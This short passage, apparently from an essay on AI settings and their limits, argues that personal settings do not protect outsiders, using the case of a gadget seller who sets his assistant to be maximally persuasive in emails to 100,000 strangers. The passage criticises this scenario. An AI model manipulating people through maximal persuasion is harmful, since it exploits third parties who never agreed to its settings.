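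Personal settings also don't protect people outside the conversation. The gadget seller would set his assistant to be as persuasive as possible, and the 100,000 strangers who receive his emails can't change that setting.
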